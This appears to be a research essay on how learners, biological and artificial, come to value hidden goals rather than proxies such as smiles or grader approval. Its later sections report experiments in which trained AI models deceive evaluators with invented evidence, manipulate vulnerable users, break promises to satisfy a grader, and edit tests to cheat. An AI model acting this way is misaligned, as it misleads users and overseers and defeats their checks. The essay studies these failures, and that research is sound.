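Another reader pointed out that animals had circuits for controlling hunger and fear long before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex learns to predict what those circuits will do. This is why just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner expected that some of this happens, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

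### How concern could reach someone out of sight

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, has developed a more detailed account. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he compares the concepts in the cortex to a vast set of unlabelled data entries. An innate circuit would somehow have to respond to the entries that mean a friend is upset. His proposed solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), has five steps:

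1. Simple innate detectors respond to a human face, voice or way of walking, and switch on a signal that a person is present.
2. A learning system finds out which concepts in the cortex go with that signal. Later, the thought of a friend can switch the signal on when nobody is in the room.
3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly disregards sensations from its own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is then one it associates with the other person.
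4. A predictor that has learned from the brain's own pleasure and distress responds to this represented feeling, which gives an estimate of how the other person feels.
5. If the brain treats the other person as a friend, their apparent pleasure produces reward and their apparent distress produces punishment. For an enemy, the effects are reversed. Both are stronger when the person seems important.

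In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss who is stressful to talk to, and one predictor learns to predict that stress. The predictor in step 4 learns only from what the brain represents its own body as feeling, so it responds only if Zoe seems stressed herself, however stressful she is to talk to.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes asks what would happen if the brain punished only the sight of a spider. Someone who knew that a spider was behind them might feel afraid at first, by association. But no punishment would follow, so the fear would fade, and closing their eyes would come to seem as good as leaving the room. In reality, the fear lasts because the circuit that produces the punishment responds to the belief that a spider is there as well as to the sight of it. Similarly, the belief that a distant friend is happy can produce real reward.

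Like the circuit that responds only to visible spiders, the household assistant's smile program responds only to what is in view. Even if the assistant came to care about its owner while the owner was out of view, the program would never reward that concern, and further training could gradually remove it.

Byrnes's account also predicts some human failings. If a friend's distress is unpleasant to think about, looking away stops the unpleasantness without helping the friend, so the feeling diverges from the friend's welfare. People can also escape the feeling in other ways, for example by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is really fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention. He suggests that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion, and that anxiety keeps their attention on the problem. People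 also err in the other direction, as when someone worries about a teddy bear's welfare.

Byrnes is confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the next two, but considers the particular circuit in the last step speculative. Some evidence supports the innate detectors. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (2020) notes that human babies respond preferentially to faces and face-like images, and proposes that the detector is in the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old part of the brain. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2024) found that neurons in this region in macaque monkeys respond more strongly to faces within 40 milliseconds of an image appearing, before the face areas of the cortex respond. The combined activity of these neurons distinguishes faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy.

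However, Yu and colleagues also found that the preference almost disappeared when they inactivated the main relay between the eye and the cortex. The quick response therefore depends on signals that pass through the early visual cortex, and experience may partly shape it. The result is good evidence for a fast, crude face detector, but weaker evidence that it is innate.

Rat behavior offers a hint about the later steps. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they were on friendly terms. He thinks rats could plausibly have a circuit like the one in step 5, but says the result can be explained without one. For example, a freed rat might squeak happily, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding. A rat would free its companion whether it valued the squeak or the companion's relief. To tell which it valued, an experimenter would have to separate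 the two, perhaps by playing a recording of the squeak.

### The reward paradox

In a video game, a program keeps score and passes the number to the learner, but nothing in nature does this for an animal. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the *reward paradox*. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensory observations like any others, so an animal has to work out what they are worth. Evolution has clearly provided mechanisms for needs such as hunger. But a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and it is hard to see how a fixed circuit could allow for that.

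Their solution extends an old theory of bodily needs. An animal has a desired level, or *setpoint*, for each need, and reward is the amount by which an action brings the animal closer to its setpoints:

reward = distance before the action − distance after it

Suppose an animal needs 3 more units of food and 3 more units of water to reach its setpoints. If we combine the two shortages like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, its distance from the setpoints is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. The reward is the reduction in this distance. Two units of food would reduce the distance to √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, for a reward of 1.08. One unit of each would reduce it to √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, for a reward of 1.41, so the animal prefers the mixture. Once it has had enough to eat, more food brings no reward. Laboratory studies can easily miss this, because researchers tend to end the session when a monkey is no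 longer thirsty enough to work for water.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn new setpoints for goals such as financial stability and moral worth. A parent might have one for a child's well-being. But the parent's brain can compare the setpoint only with an estimate of how the child is doing. It could therefore reduce the difference between them either by helping the child or by becoming convinced that the child is fine. Setpoints explain how a hidden goal could produce reward, but they don't explain what keeps the estimate accurate.

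People can learn from signs with no innate value. Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, asked students to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, it produced an abstract image that the researchers had just labelled as the goal, and a wrong answer produced a different image. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

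| Experiment | Students | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal image on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same goal image throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Molinaro and Collins found that a single instruction was enough to make a meaningless image work as feedback, though not quite as well as points. This was partly because the students had to remember a new goal each time, and there were also signs that they found the images less rewarding than points. People can therefore learn from more than innate signals. But the students saw the image whenever they succeeded, so the experiment does not show how anyone comes to value something they never see.

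### Reward as evidence of something hidden

Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that the puzzle arises because we treat reward as both a simple signal that an innate circuit can produce and what the agent is ultimately trying to get. If reward is only the signal from food, sex or pain, then love and science are just ways of getting more of that signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals such as a child's flourishing, we need to explain how people acquire those goals, since learning a goal seems to require an earlier goal to learn from.

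On De Font-Reaulx's view, called *evidentialism*, the agent is trying to get a hidden quantity called *basic value*, and reward signals are evidence about it. De Font-Reaulx compares these signals to light on the retina, which helps a person judge how far away a tree is, though the judgement is about the tree, not the retina.

The learning rule can stay the same. In *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method that also describes the activity of some dopamine neurons, the learner keeps an estimate of how much value will follow each situation. After each step it corrects the old estimate by the error

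error = signal + estimate for the new situation − estimate for the old situation

If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which produces a signal of 1, the mouse raises its estimate of the sound's value. De Font-Reaulx proves that a learner following this rule can learn the true values, even though the signal is only evidence of them, if the signal is *unbiased*. This means that the signal's average for any given step equals the basic value of that step. The proof also assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each situation.

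Noise does no lasting harm under this condition. Suppose fruit has a basic value of 0.8 and doughnuts 0.2. If the signal is 1 after 80% of fruit and 20% of doughnuts, and 0 otherwise, the learner's estimates will settle near 0.8 and 0.2. In de Font-Reaulx's example of failure, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. If fruit produces a signal of 0.5 and doughnuts 0.9, the estimates will settle at those numbers. The learner will then prefer doughnuts, and eating more of them will make it more confident in its estimate of their value.

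An unbiased signal is sufficient for good choices but not necessary. In the household example, smiles slightly understate the effect of helping, since the owner is happy 80% of the time and smiles 74% of the time, but helping still produces more smiles than ignoring. A learner could remove this bias by subtracting 0.1 from the smile rate and dividing by 0.8, which gives the correct 0.80 for helping and 0.30 for ignoring. But no fixed correction will work once the assistant can cause smiles in a new way, such as asking. The same correction gives 1.06 for asking, when the true value is 0.30.

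A model of where the signal comes from could help. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) makes a similar proposal with the example of escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Someone enjoys the dish and concludes that escamoles are good, then feels disgust when they learn what they ate. But they know that they automatically recoil from putting insects in their mouth, which would explain the disgust whether or not the dish conflicts with anything they value, so they give the disgust less weight. An assistant with a good world model makes the same inference when it discounts a smile that it asked for.

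De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would not stimulate its own reward circuits, because that would only produce misleading evidence about what it wants. The argument depends on the agent knowing where the signal came from. In people, that knowledge is not always enough, since those with addictions often know the signal comes from the drug and still want it.

A deeper difficulty is that De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an agent's estimates of it correct. But a signal can be biased only relative to some correct value. In the sugar example, we assumed that the target was healthy eating, though someone could equally say that the person values sweetness and that the signal is accurate. Until we can decide between these descriptions, evidentialism explains how an agent could value something hidden,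 but not which hidden thing a particular person values.

### Whether people would settle for the experience

Philosophers have tried to answer part of that question by asking people directly. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a person can experience bringing about world peace, or "loving someone and being loved in return", without any of it really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that they want more than pleasant experiences.

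Most people refuse, but they may simply be reluctant to leave the life they know. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a 2010 study. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told three groups of students different things about the real life waiting for them. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports the results of two further versions that Dan Weijers tested later.

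| Scenario | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard: in reality you are in a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard: no details about your real life | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard: in reality you are a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers: Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers: what a stranger called Boris should do | 82 | 54.5% |

Half of the De Brigard students who were offered a rich artist's life outside the machine chose to stay in it. Nearly all the students would have left if they cared only about contact with reality, and most of this group should have left if they cared only about pleasant experiences and expected to enjoy the artist's life. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard attributes such answers to *status quo bias*, a preference for what one already has, and to a dislike of risk. With only 24 people in the group, though, a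 result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

Weijers wrote a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life. Survey participants had to judge which choice was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family, friends and society. A slight majority chose the machine, although with only 82 participants the true split could be even. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that Nozick's experience machine is therefore a poor objection to the view that only pleasure is good for us.

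*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with less disruptive alternatives. About 29% of people were willing to connect to the machine, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects. The pill's experiences are no more in touch with reality than the machine's, so some of the resistance must be to the machine itself rather than to losing touch with reality.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses an argument by the philosopher Eden Lin that avoids the choice. Lin compares two people whose lives feel exactly the same, one in reality and the other in a machine. If the first person is better off, something besides experience must matter. This comparison removes the status quo, but because the lives feel the same, people can prefer the real one without accepting a worse experience. Even a very weak preference for reality could therefore produce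 a unanimous answer.

The surveys therefore show that many people would give up some contact with reality for a better experience, and that Nozick's original scenario exaggerates how many would refuse. They are less informative about caring for others. Weijers excluded Boris's family and friends from consideration to focus on what was good for Boris, but they are the people whose happiness Boris could value without observing it. A closer test would ask parents to choose between a thriving child they believe is miserable and a miserable child they believe is thriving. A parent who chose the first would give up peace of mind for the sake of a fact they would never learn.

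### How much a face reveals

If concern for others starts from innate reactions to faces, its accuracy depends partly on how well faces show feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a large 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, distinguished how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion from how often they make it when they don't. These rates correspond to the 0.9 and 0.1 in the household example. The review found the usual expressions unreliable by both measures. For instance, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

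The average correlation of 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols reported between felt and shown emotion supports the same conclusion. Squaring it gives 0.09, so the predicted expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in how strongly people said they felt the emotion. The correlation is also close to the 0.31 for the weaker sign in the household example, where Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guaranteed almost nothing. The comparison is loose because 0.30 is an average over six emotions, not the correlation between smiles and happiness.

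Smiling is an imperfect sign of happiness because it depends heavily on company. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston watched bowlers in the 1970s and found that they often smiled when looking at or talking to their friends, but not necessarily after a good score. Fernández-Dols later found a similar pattern among Olympic gold medallists, who smiled mainly while interacting with other people during the medal ceremony, though they were presumably happy throughout.

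If company produces smiles regardless of mood, the problem is more serious than a low correlation alone, because an assistant that counts smiles could raise its score by inviting visitors, whether or not the owner likes having them. Agents trained from faces would have the same weakness. Adding voices and body language, as Hibbard proposed, helps only to the extent that company does not affect them in the same way. People also judge mood from what others say, what has happened to them and how they behaved in the past, which is probably why a polite smile at a funeral misleads hardly anyone.

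### Animals that follow the wrong cue

Insects often have no such second source of information. Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a cue that used to lead animals to something good now leads them to something harmful. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the females' wing cases do.

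Gwynne and Rentz put four of these bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and in all they saw six males mount bottles. The males did not leave until someone removed them, and ants attacked one of them. This very small trial cannot show how much the bottles harmed the population, but it does show that the behaviour could start and continue without a real beetle.

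Insects that lay eggs in water provide a better-controlled example. Many find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, in which the waves vibrate mostly from side to side. In a study reported in 2010, Gábor Horváth and colleagues set out solar panels and other surfaces in the field and recorded which attracted mayflies, horseflies and other insects. At certain angles the panels polarised almost 100% of the light they reflected, compared with about 30–70% for typical water. Mayflies tried to lay eggs over the panels more often than over less polarising surfaces, including water.

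The panels attracted insects more strongly than water did because they polarised more of the light they reflected. The researchers also tested panels divided by white lines, which do not polarise light. These were 10 to 26 times less attractive than the same panels without the lines. This is strong evidence that the insects were following polarised light, since the lines changed little else.

Neither the beetles nor the mayflies seem to learn from the mistake. A mayfly dies soon after laying, so it could never find out that its eggs had dried up on a panel. Only natural selection could correct the behaviour, over many generations. Goslings do learn, but only early on. According to *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, they learn whom to follow from what they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and will accept a boot or a box if their mother is absent. Byrnes suggests that the learned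 image then stays fixed, so a brief error by a crude detector can last long after the gosling could see real geese.

For the beetle, the "target" is mating with females, because that is what caused the behaviour to evolve. We call its attraction to the bottle a mistake by that standard. Nobody intended the beetle to find a mate, and the beetle need not have any goal beyond the shiny brown surface. Even a beetle that could understand the difference between a bottle and a female might not care about it.

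### Proxy failure and stable preferences

In a 2024 review, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Yohan John and colleagues argue that cases like these belong in the same category as failures in economics and government. The dead rats are from colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and people cut off the tails but left the rats alive to breed. John and colleagues call this *proxy failure*. They argue that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect measure of a goal, there is pressure towards whatever raises the measure, and the measure tends to become a worse guide to the goal. The failure is often only partial, because other pressures can limit it.

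The Hanoi case fits this account well, since the people collecting tails had a reason to look for easier ways to get them. The household assistant is similar, because training would favour asking for smiles as soon as the assistant tried it. The beer bottle is a different case, in which an old cue failed because the world had changed, without anything having adapted to exploit it. Brewers did not design the bottle to attract beetles, and it would be no more attractive if more beetles responded to it.

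In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) disputes how the review applies this to the brain. The review treats the organism's fitness or well-being as the brain's goal, and addiction as a case of a misguided reward signal leading away from it. Ainslie objects that evolution is slow, and that birth control can improve people's lives while reducing the number of their children. He argues that, over a lifetime, people can form goals only from patterns of reward. In his view, addictive and ordinary choices come from the same process, so a misguided signal cannot be the difference between them.

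He instead looks at how preferences change over time. A drug may be overwhelmingly attractive when it is within reach and unattractive the day before or after. On this view, a goal is something a person still wants once temporary preferences have passed. If someone wanted the drug equally at all times, it would be hard to distinguish from any other goal except by its eventual effect on fitness.

This test is a reasonable way to decide what a person's own goals are, and it could help evidentialism with the sugar example. If someone wants doughnuts only when they can smell them and prefers healthy food the rest of the time, there is more reason to count healthy eating as the target. The test would not work for the household assistant, because the company set its target. An assistant that wanted smiles steadily and without regret would still diverge from what the company intended.

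Ainslie also offers an explanation of why hidden goals are especially prone to substitution. When people cannot observe a goal, they form beliefs about it, and a belief can be rewarding in imagination whether or not it predicts anything. One of his examples is an owner's belief that a painting is by Matisse. Such a belief persists because it is distinctive and easy to grasp, and it may become a goal in its own right. A person's confidence that a distant friend is happy could work the same way, which would explain why some people prefer not to ask how the friend is.

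### What carries over to artificial learners

Humans show that a learner can start from crude reward and come to care about things it never observes, but not that a trainer can choose those things. A childless person who gives their savings to strangers has values quite unlike those natural selection would favour. We approve because we share the person's values. A company that trained an assistant would want it to have the values the company intended, which is harder to achieve.

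Evolutionary traps generalize most directly because they require little of the learner. Any system that responds to a fixed cue can encounter an object that has more of the cue than the target does. The solar panel case also shows that changing the object is sometimes easier than changing the system that responds to it.

Byrnes's account depends on features that artificial learners often lack. In his theory, the brain learns to recognise pleasure and distress in others by using its own as labelled examples. Developers have no comparable record of what their users feel and must rely on ratings or other signs. Byrnes also proposes innate reward circuits that respond to the learner's beliefs, so that concern for an absent friend continues to bring reward. The reward models used in RLHF generalise from the cases people judged to new ones, but they usually score the trained model's visible output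 rather than its beliefs about a hidden state.

Brains go on learning from reward throughout life, while developers often train a model and then release it with its parameters fixed. Fixing the parameters protects the model's good values from later bad feedback, but also prevents it from learning from the consequences of its bad ones.

Unlike the genome, which must specify the brain's reward circuits before the brain has formed any concepts, developers can stop at any point in training, examine what a network has learned and change how they reward it. Turner's argument applies to instructions written before the learner has formed its concepts, so it does not rule out finding those concepts afterwards.

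## Experiments with trained agents

Experimenters can measure how far an agent's proxy diverges from its target. They can also ask whether the agent could have represented the target, which requires the right information and a model that can use it. It is harder to tell whether the agent's behaviour comes from a learned value or only from a learned *habit*, a response that training has attached to certain situations. As with the assistant that valued a tidy kitchen, experimenters can test this by changing the situation and seeing whether the agent looks for a new way to get the same result.

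### Simulated hands, coins and mazes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2017) helped to establish RLHF. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the clip that showed better behaviour. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

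In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object using feedback from evaluators, who saw the scene from a single camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it was grasping. This is an early example of what Lang and colleagues later called deceptive inflation. OpenAI, which published the example, added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

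A program that controls a simulated hand normally receives the positions of the fingers and the object, so this one could probably have represented a grasp. It had no obvious way to represent the camera, but training could still favour hovering in a certain place because hovering there earned approval. Moving the camera would have been a simple test. If the program valued looking successful, it would have moved the hand to block the new view, rather than returning to the old spot out of habit. OpenAI reported no such test, and a habit is enough to explain the behaviour.

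Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward signal is accurate. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Agents did this much less often if the coin had been somewhere else in just a few per cent of the training levels.

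The coin was visible to the agent on the screen, but running right had always led to it during training, so the agent had little need to look for it. The agent could handle levels it had never seen, so it was not repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues describe it as competently pursuing the wrong goal. But a rule such as "move right, and jump when something is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour without the agent valuing the end of the level.

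In another of the 2022 environments, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. After training, it often went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes eleven channels in such a network that tracked the location of the cheese. By changing the activity of these channels, the researchers could partly control where the mouse went. The network therefore used the cheese's location some of the time. The researchers concluded that it had several goals, which applied in different contexts. This is close to what Turner's theory predicts, although Turner was one of the researchers.

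### Faces as a source of reward

Hibbard wanted machines to learn from people's expressions. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) tested whether faces carry enough information for an agent to learn from. They recruited 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes teaching an agent to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one key to reward what it had just done and another to punish it. The agent used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

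Visitors trained their agents in groups of up to four, usually with family or friends, while a camera recorded each person's face. The researchers told some visitors that the agent would also learn from their expressions, but only the key presses trained the agents, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult. Some groups also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agents. The researchers excluded 63 visitors, most of whom had misunderstood the instructions, given feedback at random or interrupted their families.

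Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which key a visitor had pressed from the two seconds of video around each key press. They used about 207,000 key presses and always tested the network on people who were not in its training data. Random guessing was right about half the time.

| Condition | Visitors | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 109 | 66% |
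| Told to use their faces as well | 100 | 70% |
| Key presses and a leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Told to use their faces, with a leaderboard | 154 | 78% |

The leaderboard raised accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, and the instruction to use facial expressions raised it by 4 or 5. So faces were easiest to read when people were deliberately making expressions and competing with their relatives. The network was wrong about a third of the time in the first condition, which is the closest to everyday life.

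An agent could in principle learn from such a network. In the first condition, the network recognised 62% of rewards and 69% of punishments. If a reward counts as 1 and a punishment as −1, an action that always deserved reward would receive 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 on average, and one that always deserved punishment would receive 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38. If the errors were random and the agent received enough feedback, it would learn to prefer the first action.

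Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the first three conditions, agents did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, they reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 with the correct key in place of the network's guess. Perhaps the sessions were too short, or the network kept misreading the same people.

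The game score was also an imperfect measure of learning. Visitors could quickly teach an agent to run right, which brought the most points, but many then tried to teach it things like picking up mushrooms, which brought none. Scores fell partway through training even when agents learned from the real key presses. Some of that fall may have happened because agents were learning what their trainers wanted.

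The experiment gave the proxy little opportunity to diverge from the target. The network processed faces only from moments when visitors were pressing a key, so it never had to distinguish smiles related to the agent from other smiles. A live system would have to, and Li and colleagues mention this as one of the problems that kept them from running one. The replayed agents also could not influence the recorded faces, so they could not learn a trick that made people smile.

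The TAMER agent could not have represented a trainer's happiness. Its input described Mario and the two most important objects nearby, and it considered only the immediate feedback for its next action. Its designers programmed it to pursue predicted approval, so its behaviour provides no evidence about whether training creates such a value.

Li and colleagues describe two smaller studies in which live agents did learn from faces. Veeriah and colleagues had one well-trained user teach a system which grip to select. Gordon and colleagues placed a robot tutor in preschool classrooms with 34 children for two months, and rewarded it when software detected engagement and positive feelings in their faces. The robot learned to adapt how it motivated each child. It was closer to the household assistant, because it could affect the expressions that determined its reward. Researchers could test for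 divergence by checking whether it found ways to make children look engaged that did not help them learn.

### Answers that persuade evaluators

People evaluating a language model can read everything it writes, but they may not have time to check whether it is true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. In another, it wrote computer programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge each output, and the researchers compared their judgements with the correct ones.

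RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. It raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points for questions about stories and 18.3 points for programs. The trained models invented evidence or chose it selectively, and argued consistently for false answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

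These models had learned a lot about stories and programs in pretraining, so they could represent correctness in general. It is less clear whether they represented particular answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes can detect models deliberately trained to mislead, but they did not work reliably on these models. The models may have represented their wrong answers as correct, or represented the errors in a way the probes missed.

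A persuasive style could also be a habit. Confident writing with plenty of evidence gets approval whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model can learn to write that way without aiming to persuade anyone. By contrast, a model that valued approval should change its arguments when it learns that its evaluator checks quotations or runs more tests.

In 2025, Micah Carroll and colleagues cast doubt on these effect sizes. They reviewed the study's code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They agreed that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but considered the study poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has that effect.

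### Users who reward manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from a chatbot's users instead of paid evaluators. Other language models played the users. The four settings included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings.

The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the simulated users. When the booking system failed, one assistant told users it had made their booking. Another chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a difficult week.

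In a further experiment, only 2% of users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to identify them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with the rest. This can happen because training can strengthen how a model talks to one kind of user without weakening how it talks to everyone else. Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with susceptible users, and about 13% of such samples would include none.

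Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity largely failed to detect this manipulation.

The model probably could represent what was good for its users. It had learned from pretraining that methamphetamine is harmful, and it gave most users acceptable advice. It treated users differently, so it had more than a single fixed habit, but two habits, one for each kind of user, would explain the results as well as a value for approval would. If susceptible users began to reward honesty, a model that valued approval would change its behavior as soon as it had this information, while a model with habits would need more training.

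Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, though OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests that the danger extends beyond simulations. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* extends the result to other kinds of feedback by training language models in four games with loopholes, including one that rewarded a proxy metric and another that let the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

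### Changing what a model believes about its evaluator

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model aims for approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to test this by changing what language models believed about their evaluator. A similar change for the household assistant would be learning that its program now rewards frowns. They call the evaluator the *grader*, and call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

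Sometimes a model's reasoning makes this dependence obvious. A version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model's reasoning can leave this dependence out. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Apollo Research found that two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned it in 30–32%.

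Telling a model what its grader wants can also mislead researchers, because the model may suspect a test. In one example from Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 recognised that a choice between the grader's preferences and the users' was a test, and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. They first described an imaginary world, such as one where OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style. A language model extracted facts from this description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. These described what people or programs preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the trained model had no behaviour to copy. This precaution was sensible, given the preliminary results that Hu, Wright and colleagues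 report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They found that training a model on documents that only discussed its tendency to reward hack could raise or lower how often it did so.

The first attempts changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and their results were hard to interpret. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a certain style after learning that EU law favoured it, because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. In the final version, two parties have opposite preferences, so the model cannot please both.

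The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control. Most of the tests concerned harmless choices in the Python programming language, such as single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line *comprehension*. The researchers trained two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

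grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general liking for comprehensions would affect both copies and cancel out.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly ranked the grader slightly above users for the model trained to please users. Apollo Research attributes this to weak training, partly because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training.

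The main experiment compared four *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that improved its capabilities and did not include safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over every other party increased between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four tests they examined most closely and uncertain on the other two.

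The researchers then compared how the earliest and latest checkpoints chose between honesty and finishing a task. The documents described the grader as rewarding one and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other. Each model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each model broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

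| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 40% | 24% |
| Latest | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the earliest checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the latest. At that checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking, while the belief that it rewards finishing had little effect because the model had broken its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

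The method also gave higher readings for two models after Redwood Research trained them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Since the documents did not mention this kind of cheating, the training must have changed more than the models' habit of editing tests.

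The latest o3 checkpoint could represent both what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. In one transcript that the researchers selected, its reasoning included the fact that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments provide, because the model's reasoning stated what its developers were supposed to want before it did something else.

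A habit of breaking promises could not explain the difference between the two copies, but a more general habit might, such as working out what the grader wants on programming tasks and doing it. The model might also value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it as a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish these motives. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning rejected the common view that o3 was simply seeking reward on each task, and wrote that "we can't tell what it is".

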